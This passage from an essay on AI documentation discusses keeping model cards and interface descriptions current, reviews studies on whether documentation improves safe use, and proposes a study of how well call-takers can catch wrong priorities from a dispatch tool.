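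Long documents are hard to keep up to date, as their critics say, but some fields, such as the timer setting and the version number, can come straight from the software. In *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), developers who had to manage two sets of notes spent considerable time comparing them, and a tool that synchronized the two removed the inconsistencies.

However, software can't easily supply the reason for a design choice, such as why priority 4 waits for confirmation. Winecoff and Bogen warn that the parts people must update by hand include some of the most important for managing risk, and are also the most likely to go out of date. A provider could have a named person check those parts before each release to help keep them current.

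### Whether better documents lead to safer use

Winecoff and Bogen found little empirical evidence that directly links documentation to better governance, though some studies measure other benefits. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that weekly downloads of 42 popular models with little or no documentation rose by 29% after researchers added detailed model cards. This gives developers a commercial reason to write better cards, but it doesn't show that the models were used more safely.

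The closest test of use is a game in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), in which 60 people each flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside one controlled by software. Before the main rounds, 20 of them read a six-page document about the software, 20 practised with it for one round, and 20 did neither. Average scores were nearly the same, at 1,287 points for the readers, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the rest.

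The document changed how people played. Readers took direct control of the second aircraft more often and used its automatic mode less. They quickly learned to give that aircraft the dangerous work because it could withstand more damage. But many stuck to this cautious plan and missed the highest scores. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they had read. The game did not measure how often people accepted wrong outputs, so it can't show whether the document reduced over-reliance.

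It is more useful as a guide to what such a document should contain. Participants mainly valued knowing how the software made decisions and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found the formulas behind its priorities too complex to use while playing. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured training and a chance to experiment.

Call-takers are unlikely to read an interface description, so any effect on safety would mostly be indirect. The description might help the provider notice a hazard, an authority ask about it, or an ambulance service decide how many people to put on a shift. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, people who had documentation about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. People without it often recognised similar concerns when a researcher prompted them, and both groups struggled to plan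 how to address them.

None of these studies tested an interface description. A researcher could do so by choosing several tools with known hazards, giving some assessors the two-sentence description and others the fuller one, and counting how many of the known hazards each group found and how many false ones it reported. That would test the claim that a bare description cannot support an assessment of oversight. To find out whether better descriptions make use safer, the researcher would also have to track what providers and deployers changed as a result, and whether operators then accepted fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones.

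Until someone runs such a study, the reasons to prefer the fuller version are that it takes little work to write and gives an assessor information they could not otherwise get. Its entries total fewer than 500 words, and a provider that designed the timer already knows how long it runs. Testing 40 call-takers would take far more work than writing up the results, but a provider that hasn't tested its screen can say so in one sentence. The provider could put the two-sentence version at the top for readers who need only a summary, and the fields below it for those who have to judge whether call-takers can catch a wrong priority in time.
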